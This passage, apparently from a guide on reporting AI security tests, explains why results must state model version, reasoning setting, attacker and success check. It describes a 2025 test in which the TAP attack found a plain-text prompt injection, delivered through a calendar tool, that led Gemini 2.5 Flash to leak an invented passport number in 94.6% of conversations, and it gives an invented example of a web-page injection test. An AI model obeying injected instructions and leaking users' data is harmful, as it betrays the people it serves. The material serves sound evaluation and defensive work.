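The model version and reasoning setting are easy to overlook. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card for August updates, covers a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT, while the July version remained in use in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI ran the August safety tests at the models' lowest reasoning settings, whereas Wallace and colleagues had tested at roughly the high setting. A figure for "GPT-5.6 Sol" could therefore refer to either version, at quite different reasoning settings.

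The worst result for Gemini 2.5 came from tests published in May 2025. TAP, an attack that had also helped to generate the training data, queried Gemini 2.5 Flash without external safeguards about 2,160 times. It found a plain-text injection that stole an invented passport number in 94.6% of test conversations. The injection arrived through a calendar tool not used in training, and an automatic check counted a theft only if the model made the correct tool call with the number in it.

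Reports of good results need the same detail. An invented example might read: "In March 2027, an attacker model that had no part in training made 3,000 independent attempts to inject instructions through web pages into version 2.1 of the agent, at its default settings and with its usual filters. It had access only to the agent's replies. Code that checked outgoing messages found no successful theft of data, so the success rate for attacks of this kind is probably below 0.1% per attempt." This test did not cover injections through email or an attacker who can see the filter's scores.
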